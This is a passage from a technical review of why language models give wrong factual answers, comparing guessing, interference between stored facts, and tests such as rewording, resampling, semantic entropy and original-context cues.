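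In principle, a system can also avoid errors by looking answers up in a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know", although it would no longer reproduce the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues largely blame grading for the guessing that persists after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining. They propose stating a penalty in the question, for example nine points for a wrong answer, with an instruction to answer only if more than 90 per cent confident. A random birthday guess would then lose about nine points on average.

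This part rests on an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may also teach models to guess, but that claim belongs with the experiments on newly taught facts. The incentive to answer doesn't help distinguish interference from missing knowledge, because it also rewards a model for answering when crosstalk has garbled a fact it stored.

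### What a small memory does with false statements

Kalai and colleagues put no limit on memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* limits it to a fixed number of bits per fact and assumes a closed world, where the model has seen every true fact in training and any other plausible statement counts as false. The facts are random, so none of them helps to predict another. The model has to score how likely each statement is to be true.

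The main theorem covers the case where facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements. The minimum memory per fact is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the scores of true statements and those of false ones. Under logarithmic loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, the best possible memory has a surprising shape. It gives every fact the same high score $x^*$. It gives most false statements a score of zero and the remaining fraction $q^*$ the very same $x^*$. The cost is

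$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q^*} \ \text{bits per fact.}$$

At the optimum, a stricter threshold cannot filter out the doubtful statements, because they don't get middling scores. Any threshold that lets the facts through also lets through the false statements with the same score.

A simple table shows where the formula comes from. It has one slot per fact, and a fixed rule turns the text of any statement into a slot number and a 10-bit code. We assume the rule gives each fact its own slot. To store a fact, we write its code into its slot. To check a statement, we compare its code with the one stored in its slot. Every stored fact passes, and a false statement passes if its code happens to match, which has a probability of 1/1,024.

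Suppose the facts are birthplaces, with 1,000 candidate cities per person. If the memory holds nothing about a person, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one city is still fully accepted. If the person's birthplace is stored, the right city always ranks first, but a false one is often tied with it, and a model that picks among the tied cities at random gets about 36 per cent of these questions wrong. With 15 bits per fact, the two figures fall to about 3 and 1.5 per cent.

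The researchers tested the prediction on two-layer transformers that had to tell 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings. As predicted, some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The model with one parameter per string held an amount of information within about 12 per cent of the theoretical minimum for its error rates. The match was less close when training gave little weight to the true strings, because the scores of both kinds of string then spread out. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on random 13-digit numbers and on real book numbers (ISBNs). For both kinds of number, it used 14 to 22 per cent more information than the minimum.

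This differs from the previous section, where a model short of space does best to keep common facts and drop rare ones. The two are compatible because here all facts matter equally, and forgetting any of them incurs a high logarithmic loss. Real facts vary widely in frequency, so a real model probably does some of both.

In the table device, such errors are interference rather than guessing, because a false statement passes only when a stored fact has left a code in its slot that lets it pass. If the slot were empty, the statement would fail. These errors block a stored fact only when the right answer is also in memory and loses the tie. When a person has no stored birthplace, the error is like the toy case from the first section, where a neighbour's fact supplies an answer and there is nothing to block. The guessed birthdays that Kalai and colleagues describe are different because they would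 occur even with unlimited memory and do not depend on any particular stored fact.

The theorem treats statements as interchangeable labels and gives the number of false ones that a memory must accept, but not which ones. In the table device these are random, whereas in a neural network they would probably cluster around similar names. A network could also satisfy the bound by accepting whatever sounds typical. The experiments with random strings rule out this explanation, and the one with ISBNs largely rules it out, because the false numbers had the same publisher prefixes as the real ones.

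### The marks of a guess

A guess can be right. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it stored her birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to criticise earlier studies of recall, which kept every correct answer. They examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that much of this work relies on. The model could have answered 510 of them from a surface cue, and 365 concern subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorised the fact.

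PRISM builds separate sets of prompts for each way of arriving at an answer. It checks for three kinds of cue. The first is overlap between the answer and the subject's name. The second is a name that suggests the answer by itself, which PRISM tests with prompts such as "[name] is a common name in the following country:". The third is wording that suggests the answer, so that the same answer ranks high after "She was born in". PRISM counts an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the question.

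Only the recall set is limited to correct answers. The cue set uses invented subjects, so the weights can't contain anything about them, and the guesswork set uses obscure real subjects. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. The last two columns show how far the probability of the answer fell when the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the subject or to the other words.

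| Set | How the researchers chose it | Example | Without the subject | Without the other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject; correct and confident answer; no cue found | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | 80% | 15–45% |
| Cues (heuristics) | Invented subject; confident answer; one kind of cue found | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of *Ukraine* | Almost no fall | 20% |
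| Guesswork | Obscure subject; answer appears under only one paraphrase | Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia* (in fact Berlin) | 40% | 50% |

They also used causal tracing, which garbles the subject and then restores internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. For exact recall, the states that mattered were the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name, where enrichment takes place. For guesswork, late states at the final position mattered most. No position was decisive for the cue set. An equal mix of the three sets looked like exact recall on average, although two thirds of the prompts did not behave that way. The three-step account of recall by Geva and colleagues probably also describes an average over different kinds of prompts. Its claim about the subject holds up well in the recall set, but the reliance it describes on the relation words looks more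 like guesswork.

Saynova and colleagues then trained a small classifier to identify which set an example came from using its causal-tracing results, with ordinary text as a fourth option. It was right 72 to 78 per cent of the time, where chance would be 25 per cent. For GPT-2 XL it mistook only 15 of 250 guesses for exact recall, but it mistook 52 of 250 cases of exact recall for answers based on cues. However, one set has famous subjects and another has names from a fantasy-name generator, so the classifier may partly be detecting fame rather than how the model reached its answer. The researchers also report that the traces depend on how probable the answer was, and that their cue filters miss some cases.

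A guess can be very stable. GPT-2 XL gave confident answers about well over a thousand invented facts, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model has stored anything. PRISM compares successful recall with guessing, but it has no set of wrong answers to questions whose facts the model did store. In an interference error the model does look something up, so the trace might look like recall, but this is still an open question.

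### A familiar name with no fact behind it

Chat models can decline to answer, and whether they do depends partly on whether they recognise the name. *Do I Know This Entity?* found directions in Gemma 2 that mark entities as known or unknown, using sparse autoencoders, which break an internal vector down into a few active directions from a large set. The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The best directions were in the middle layers and worked similarly for basketball players, films, cities and songs. One that marks unknown entities was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry Men".

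When the researchers strengthened this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed the direction from the weights, it refused much less often. Two larger models showed similar but weaker effects. Strengthening the direction also made the attention heads that fetch attributes attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity. If the direction is mistakenly active for a known entity, it could therefore keep the model from recalling a stored fact without any rival fact being involved.

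Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusing is the default. A feature for known entities switches the refusal off for a question about Michael Jordan, but the refusal stays on for the unknown name Michael Batkin. Artificially activating the "known answer" features made the model answer, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. Without intervention, the refusal can also switch off when the model recognises a name but has nothing else stored about the person, and the model then produces a plausible made-up answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

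A model can recognise an entity without having stored the fact in the question. The criterion used for Gemma counts an entity as known if the model gets two of its attributes right, whatever else the model lacks about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026), which probes four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, also treats familiarity with an entity and the reliability of answers about it as separate properties. Suppose a model has seen the name Ilona Tarvasy often enough to recognise it but has not stored her birthplace. Recognition then keeps the model from declining to answer, so the answer has to come from a general pattern or from a similar entity.

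Crosstalk could also affect whether the model answers. If the physicist's name is close to the better-known chemist's, it might trigger the recognition feature by itself. Deleting the chemist's facts, and with them the model's familiarity with her, would then make the model refuse to answer, whereas in the strict case of interference it would bring back the answer Szeged. Neither study tested this. The response to "Michael Joordan" shows that a name one letter away from a famous one does not always trigger the recognition feature.

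The Gemma researchers also found a direction in a small chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it was more active before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. It therefore signals uncertainty, which could arise because the model has stored nothing or because two stored answers have nearly equal scores.

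### Why a guess can pass for crosstalk

Guesses and interference errors are hard to tell apart from the wrong answers alone. Both have the right type, because relation heads favour typical answers whatever the subject, and crosstalk within a relation comes from facts with the same kind of answer. Popular values also dominate both. Crosstalk alone can produce "Budapest" repeatedly, as it did in the memory with many people from Budapest, and so can guessing about Hungarian scientists.

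The rank of the correct answer also becomes less reliable as evidence of storage when some cities are more common than others. Szeged is one of Hungary's larger cities, so a general pattern would rank it high for any Hungarian physicist. A fair comparison would be to ask the model the same question about several invented Hungarian physicists and note where Szeged ranks for them. Only a clearly higher rank for Tarvasy would point to a stored fact. The "She was born in" check in PRISM is a crude version of this control. Debrecen needs a control too, because it is common enough to match the chemist's birthplace by chance. The base rate of such matches matters for any test that compares errors with neighbours.

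Some guesses seem to come from a real person with the same surname. Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 confident GPT-2 XL predictions about invented subjects in which their filters detected no cue, and left them out of their cue set. In two of these, the model gave Nina Schopenhauer's field as philosophy and Roch Chagnon's as anthropology. The researchers suspect that it mixed them up with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. If so, this is crosstalk, but it can't be hiding a stored fact, because Nina and Roch are invented. Anyone who didn't know that would have good reason to think the model had confused one real person with another.

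## Asking again: reworded questions and repeated samples

Anyone who doubts an answer can ask the question again, in the same words or different ones. Neither method needs access to the model's internal states. Some studies combine them in one test, but the two methods change different things inside the model.

A model computes the same scores each time it is given the same prompt, so repeating the question only draws another answer from the same probabilities. An answer's probability is proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is its score and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The odds of the correct answer against its strongest competitor are therefore $e^{m/T}$, where $m$ is the margin between their scores. With enough samples one can estimate the margin, but not identify the stored facts that produced it.

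Suppose the model has stored Szeged as Ilona Tarvasy's birthplace, but a leak from the chemist's fact puts Debrecen ahead by 2 points, and no other city comes close. Szeged appears in 12 per cent of samples at a temperature of 1 and in 1.8 per cent at 0.5. At the lower temperature, 15 samples will all be Debrecen 76 per cent of the time. A model with no trace of Szeged and a strong habit of answering "Budapest" for Hungarian scientists would be just as consistent. Answers can vary because a weak trace among many small leaks gives several cities similar scores, or because the model is guessing a birthday it never saw.

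### What rewording can and cannot shift

Rewording changes the key, and with it the overlaps with every stored fact. How much this helps depends on which fact is in the way. Suppose a key is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The physicist's and the chemist's subject vectors overlap by $c$. A paraphrase leaves the name alone but changes the relation vector, so that it overlaps by $\rho$ with the stored one for "born in". The scores are then

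$$\text{Szeged: } \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad \text{Debrecen: } \frac{c+\rho}{2}, \qquad \text{margin: } \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

The margin does not depend on the wording, because the paraphrase raises or lowers both scores by the same amount. If the memory holds the chemist's fact 1.2 times as strongly and $c$ is 0.8, the margin becomes $0.02 - 0.1\rho$. Debrecen then scores higher whenever $\rho$ exceeds 0.2, as it should for any reasonable paraphrase. The model would answer Debrecen under every such wording, even though it has stored Szeged.

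When the rival answer is another attribute of the same subject, such as the city where Tarvasy worked, its score depends on how much the question's wording overlaps with "worked in", so the margin is half the difference between the two relation overlaps. The model could easily answer "Where was she born?" and "Which city is she from?" differently. Rewording should therefore expose confusion between relations more readily than confusion between people with similar names.

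Real keys are not such simple sums. Words before the name can change the vector the model builds for it, though words after it cannot, because these models process text from left to right. Still, the calculation weakens the prediction that some wording will bring out a fact blocked by crosstalk. That prediction is least reliable when the crosstalk comes from a close neighbour with a similar name.

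### Thirty paraphrases and three labels

Kim and colleagues developed a protocol that uses reworded questions to sort errors. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short-answer questions from the public collections TriviaQA and SimpleQA. AI tools wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, and the researchers checked them for equivalent meaning and for hints. They combined the paraphrases with three instructions to give only the answer and five decoding settings, for a total of 450 answers per question. One decoding setting always picks the top-scoring token, and the other four sample at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 with one of two cut-offs for unlikely tokens.

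A question the model gets wrong in its original wording is a *semantic illusion* if the model answers any variant correctly. It counts as *expressed uncertainty* if the model answers no variant correctly but admits doubt at least once. If every answer is wrong and none admits doubt, it is a *confabulation*. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.

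The table shows each label's share of the wrongly answered questions, with ten variants per question. For the second row, the researchers added a fourth instruction that allows the model to reply "I don't know".

| Instructions | Never corrected, no doubt expressed (confabulation) | Corrected by some variant (semantic illusion) | Never corrected, doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
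| Answer only, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

The first column nearly empties when the models are allowed to express doubt. Of the 32 percentage points that leave it, 30 move to expressed uncertainty and two to semantic illusion, since the extra instruction gives the models more chances to produce a right answer. A single admission of doubt is enough for the uncertainty label, even among many confident wrong answers, so this shift does not show that the models recognise which facts they lack. A right answer also takes precedence over an admission, so the shares do not show how often the models would have expressed doubt about the semantic illusions.

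The second row also depends on how readily a model admits ignorance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on questions meant to lie beyond their knowledge, such as those about invented entities or recent events. The models' composite scores, which reward admitting ignorance and matching confidence to accuracy, ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The division of errors would probably be different with another pair of models.

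Kim and colleagues checked how many paraphrases the labels need by drawing smaller sets from the 30. With about ten, the labels agreed with those from all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The rate at which further paraphrases moved questions from confabulation to semantic illusion also levelled off. Phi-3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 27B gave similar curves. Changing the decoding settings mattered less. Llama's labels agreed 85 per cent of the time, even though its answers matched word for word only 34 per cent of the time.

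The researchers treat the confabulation share as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. Testing more variants can only lower the share, because a new variant can produce the right answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but it cannot undo a right answer that has already appeared. Some of the 36 per cent may be facts that the model would get right with an untried wording. Calderon and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their tests may miss a fact that the model has encoded.

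If the bound holds, the share of missing facts may be below 36 per cent, because that figure can include stored facts that a close neighbour blocks however the question is worded.

### How often a guess gets lucky

The bound holds only if a right answer shows that the model can access the fact, but the model can also guess correctly. If each guess is right with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent guesses is right with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

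| Chance of a right guess per try | At least one right in 10 tries | At least one right in 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a birthday) | 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

A 5 per cent chance of guessing correctly is plausible when the question restricts the answer to Hungarian cities or European countries. Suppose a model has stored none of the answers to 100 questions and guesses each correctly at that rate. After 30 independent tries per question, about 79 of the questions would be labelled accessible knowledge. The other 21 would be the supposed upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, although the true figure is 100. The bound therefore fails if lucky guesses are common.

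Luck alone could produce even the 62 per cent that Kim and colleagues found with ten variants. If each variant were an independent try, a guessing rate of about 9 per cent would be enough.

The tries are not independent, however. Paraphrases resemble one another, and a model that always picks its top-scoring answer may guess "Budapest" for all 30, in which case rewording adds no chances. The real figure lies somewhere between that extreme and full independence, and has to be measured.

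Two of the study's results suggest that luck is not the whole explanation. On the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17 per cent of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13 per cent, or about five and four paraphrases. A guesser with a 5 per cent chance of being right each time would get five or more right only 1.6 per cent of the time. The labels also settled at about ten paraphrases, whereas the corrected share for a 5 per cent guesser in the table almost doubles between ten tries and thirty. These results look more like a mixture of questions that the model gets right fairly often and questions that it almost never gets right.

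Neither result is conclusive. A guess with a 15 per cent chance of being right would produce about the same median, and luck is a more plausible explanation for the half of the semantic illusions at or below it. Labels would also settle early if most paraphrases repeated the same answer.

Kim and colleagues checked whether their paraphrases hinted at the answer by comparing the probability of the correct answer given each paraphrase with its probability given the original question. The difference centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases did not, on the whole, give the answer away. This does not rule out lucky guesses, because guessing would produce the same pattern. The researchers add that the models gave correct answers only for the semantic illusions, but that follows from the definition.

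If 30 wordings of the question about Tarvasy produce Szeged five times, an easy baseline for luck would be how often they produce Pécs or Miskolc, cities of comparable size. Similar counts for all three would point to guessing. The invented Hungarian physicists suggested earlier would be another baseline.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the original wording fails because associations within the prompt can make a wrong answer seem appropriate, which may or may not involve crosstalk. Their labels record only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model gave.

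### Whether the labels predict anything else

To test whether the difference between the two labels was useful in practice or just luck, Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same questions. They gave each method only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

Methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they had detected, but only about 4 per cent of the confabulations. The gap also appears for methods that do not use paraphrasing. It fits the view that the model had access to the facts behind the semantic illusions but not to those behind the confabulations.

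Luck could also explain part of this gap. Any method that disturbs the computation gives the model another chance to guess, and that guess is more likely to be right on questions where earlier guesses were right. The 30 per cent is higher than the model's median success rate under rewording, but the comparison is rough because the average rate may be well above the median.

Confabulations and semantic illusions differed less in detection than in correction. When the instructions asked only for an answer, seven methods that use uncertainty estimates missed 34 per cent of the confabulations and 36 per cent of the semantic illusions, but results varied so much between methods that this difference is not meaningful. When the models could say "I don't know", few confabulations remained, and the methods missed half of them. The methods gave their highest average scores to answers in which the model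 had admitted doubt, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucinations.

The best signal depended on the label. Methods that read the model's internal states detected confabulations better than methods that used expressed doubt or compared several answers. Methods that compare answers did best at correcting semantic illusions, as expected, since that label requires answers that differ.

Two methods that intervene while the model generates its answer also corrected a few confabulations. The researchers speculate that these methods reach knowledge that prompting can't, which would be consistent with interference blocking a stored fact however the question is worded. But one of the methods ranks a list of candidate answers, so the right answer may have come from the list.

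### Answers that change from sample to sample

The best-known method based on resampling predates this work. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to the same question and grouped those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If $P(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls into group $c$, the semantic entropy is

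$$-\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c).$$

If all ten answers name Debrecen, however they are phrased, the entropy is 0. If five name Budapest, three name Szeged and two name Debrecen, it is about 1.03. If each answer names a different city, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions and six older models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while the ordinary entropy of the word sequences, which counts differences in phrasing as uncertainty, reached 0.691.

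They attribute the errors it catches to a lack of knowledge, but their own example fits this explanation poorly. When they asked about the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug, the model sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The protocol of Kim and colleagues, which includes repeated sampling, would classify this as accessible knowledge, because it takes a right answer on any try as showing that the model can access the fact.

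The scores fit both readings. The model may have stored G12C, with a similar entry competing almost equally. Or it may have stored only that the target is some KRAS mutation and filled in the last letter from a general pattern. Semantic entropy cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how widely the answers spread, not whether the right one is among them.

The two studies also use *confabulation* in nearly opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, while Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists through every rewording. Both senses remain in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the word to answers that contradict one another across samples. A claim that confabulations come from missing knowledge is therefore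 about different errors depending on which sense the writer uses.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly set aside errors that a model repeats consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's top-scoring answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. This failure is almost inevitable because the definition selects the errors with the least entropy.

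Their comparison of model sizes is more informative. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. This result would fit the associative memory described earlier, where extra dimensions quickly remove diffuse crosstalk but do little against a close neighbour. It would fit equally well if the self-consistent errors came from a general pattern that larger models learn just as firmly as smaller ones, or from a common misconception in the training text.

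Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions or biases from later training cause self-consistent errors, but they did not test this. One of their results is some evidence against widely shared misconceptions as the cause. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Errors that come from one model's particular arrangement of keys should be specific to that model, and most of these were. But the Llama model is five times as large and probably knows more of the answers, which could also explain the low overlap.

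The table combines the two kinds of repetition and lists possible causes of each result. The names apply when the model expresses no doubt.

| Repeated samples | Reworded questions | Name in Farquhar and colleagues | Name in Kim and colleagues | Causes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary | Some give the right answer | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Weak trace among rivals; lucky guess |
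| Answers vary | None does | Confabulation | Confabulation | No trace, with many plausible guesses; trace too weak to surface |
| Same wrong answer | Some give the right answer | Outside their definition | Semantic illusion | Strong rival under one wording, such as another attribute of the subject; effect of the prompt; lucky guess |
| Same wrong answer | None does | Outside their definition | Confabulation | Close neighbour with a similar name; habitual guess; misconception learned in training |

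Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found many cases that fit the third row, where a model knows the fact but gives a wrong answer without the hesitation one might expect. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, the test of knowledge described earlier, then put the same questions inside a longer prompt. One version was a child's request for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and included deliberate spelling mistakes.

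Some of the answers now turned out wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the second most probable one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The researchers had already discarded between 10 and 45 per cent of the apparent errors because these might have been correct answers in another form, so the remaining errors are probably real.

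For the chat version of Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the errors under the child's prompt had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. In those cases the correct answer's first token had a probability of at most 0.1, so it was at least 2.2 points behind. The same model had given the right answer in all six earlier attempts, so a different introduction was enough to turn a positive margin into a large negative one.

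Noise does not explain these errors either. Of the confident errors Llama made on TriviaQA under at least one of the two introductions, 27 per cent occurred under both, compared with about 4 per cent for randomly chosen errors. A confident, repeatable wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

Wrong answers that follow these introductions are also poor evidence of interference, because the introductions are not paraphrases. They add a situation and characters. A model that continues a story about students who only need to pass may answer as such a student would, without any neighbouring fact being involved. This objection applies less to the child's request, which asks for real help. Simhi and colleagues did not examine whether the wrong answers belonged to similar entities, or whether removing a rival fact would have restored the right ones.

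## Cues, original context and thinking as tests of storage

Unlike rewording and resampling, some tests give the model help beyond the original question. They supply the text in which the fact first appeared, the beginning of the answer or a list of options, or they let the model write out its reasoning first. If the help does not contain the answer and the model still gets it right, the answer came from the weights, either because the model had stored the fact or because it worked the answer out from other facts.

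Help such as a cue also makes guessing easier. Suppose a model answers that Ilona Tarvasy was born in Debrecen, and a researcher makes it begin its answer with "Sz". That rules out Debrecen and Budapest and leaves mainly Szeged, Székesfehérvár, Szombathely and Szolnok. A model that has stored Szeged should now produce it, whether the chemist's fact or a habit of naming the capital had interfered. But Szeged is the largest of the four cities, so a model that knows nothing about Tarvasy would probably name it too. The cue is therefore evidence of storage only if it improves answers by more than the information in the cue can explain.

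### Finishing the text of the page

Calderon and colleagues' WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the questions include the page's text up to Paterson's name, typically about 100 words, and ask the model either to continue the text or to name the bassist. Four questions omit the text. Two of these ask for the bassist, once in the page's wording and once more casually, and two ask in reverse which band Paterson formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four, with three wrong options each.

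Thirteen models answered each question eight times, and another language model graded the answers. Let $g(q)$ be the share of correct answers to question $q$ among those the grader could mark as right or wrong. If $E_f$ contains the two questions that supply the text and $Q_f$ the four open questions without it, then a model

$$\text{encodes } f \text{ if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E_f, \qquad \text{knows } f \text{ if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f .$$

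The researchers ran the test for knowing both with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers. They ran the test for encoding only without thinking, so that the model could not deduce the answer step by step. Together the two tests sort facts into five profiles, and the table gives each profile's share for five of the models.

| Model | Not encoded, not known | Encoded, not known even with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, known without thinking | Not encoded, known with thinking |
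|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85% | 13% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 32% | 9% | 36% | <1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 66% | <1% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 12% | 22% | 62% | <1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% | <1% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them without thinking, and 11 to 12 per cent with thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly fail to access facts they have encoded, rather than lacking the knowledge.

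The definitions make the recall gap look larger than it is. A fact counts as encoded if one of two questions succeeds, but as known only if all four do. If a model had an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each of the six questions, with or without the text, it would encode 98 per cent of the facts but know only 52 per cent. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. Still, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 83 per cent of the facts it encodes and both reverse questions for 74 per cent, but all four for only about 65 per cent. Counting only the direct questions would roughly halve its recall gap.

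That leaves 17 per cent of encoded facts, which GPT-5 can complete from the preceding text but not when asked directly. It may have guessed the answers from that text. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers that the preceding text does not make guessable, and Gemma 3 1B reproduces only 14 per cent of them, so the text clearly doesn't help a weak model much. But a strong model knows far more about Glasgow bands of the 1980s and could infer more from the same paragraph. Running the test on pages written after a model's training ended would show how often it completes facts it cannot have stored.

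If the page is not simply a hint, it may succeed because it restores the key under which training stored the fact. Suppose that this key is the sum of a subject vector and a vector for the surrounding text, both of length 1 and at right angles, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. (The relation contributes equally to both people's keys and drops out.) The chemist's key has the same form. Her subject vector overlaps with the physicist's by $c$, the text around her fact is unrelated, and the memory holds her fact $r$ times as strongly. A bare question supplies only the subject vector, while the original page supplies both parts. The margins of Szeged over Debrecen are then

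$$\text{bare question: } \frac{1-rc}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{original text: } 1-\frac{rc}{2}.$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $r = 1.2$, the bare question gives −0.06 and the original text gives 0.46. In this picture, the original text can elicit a fact that a close neighbour would block under every paraphrase, so failing the encoding test is better evidence that the fact is missing than failing thirty paraphrases.

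Recovering the fact in its original context is weaker evidence about what was blocking it, because the text also raises the score of Szeged itself from 0.71 to 1. That would be enough to beat a general pattern that gives Budapest 0.8, so recovery is consistent with both crosstalk and a habitual guess that overrode a weakly stored fact.

### Rare facts, reversed questions and lists of options

To see which encoded facts the models fail to recall, Calderon and colleagues compared the most visited fifth of their pages with the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalls 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it encodes, but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones.

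Both crosstalk and general patterns would produce this result, crosstalk because rare facts have weaker signals. The benchmark's rare facts are only relatively rare, since they all come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other sources. A physicist who appears on a handful of web pages is much more obscure than the least visited fifth of their sample, so the figure of 94.5 per cent is weak evidence about her.

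Reversed questions account for much of the rest. For 40 to 50 per cent of the facts that count as not known, the larger models fail only when the question is reversed. Crosstalk is not the obvious explanation for these failures, since the model learned the lookup in the other direction. A recall failure in this benchmark is therefore often a different kind of error from giving a neighbour's birthplace instead of Tarvasy's.

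The disadvantage of reverse questions disappears in multiple choice, where nine of the 13 models did better on them than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only to produce it. That may be right, but the answer options can also help a model choose correctly. A model that guesses at random among four options would pass a question (at least five right out of eight) about 3 per cent of the time. The options for the bassist of Love and Money are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr were both in Friends Again, so a model that knows that band's members can rule them out and guess between the other two, which passes more than a third of the time. The list for the reverse question includes Friends Again, which the question rules out.

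Lists could also test for crosstalk directly, because the researcher chooses the wrong options. Suppose a model picks Szeged for Tarvasy from a list with Pécs, Győr and Miskolc, but picks Debrecen when it replaces Pécs. If the same swap has much less effect for invented Hungarian physicists, the chemist's fact probably caused the error. The wrong options in WikiProfile match the answer in type and theme, which makes them plausible but does not specifically select neighbours.

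Calderon and colleagues compared formal and casual wordings on WikiProfile in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any of them. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, in the previous section, that 62 per cent of the errors were corrected by at least one of ten variants. The WikiProfile tests compare overall success rates, which stay the same if casual wording corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

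### Starting the answer for the model

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller cue. They started the response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English trivia and search questions. Their main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, so the cue never gives away the whole answer.

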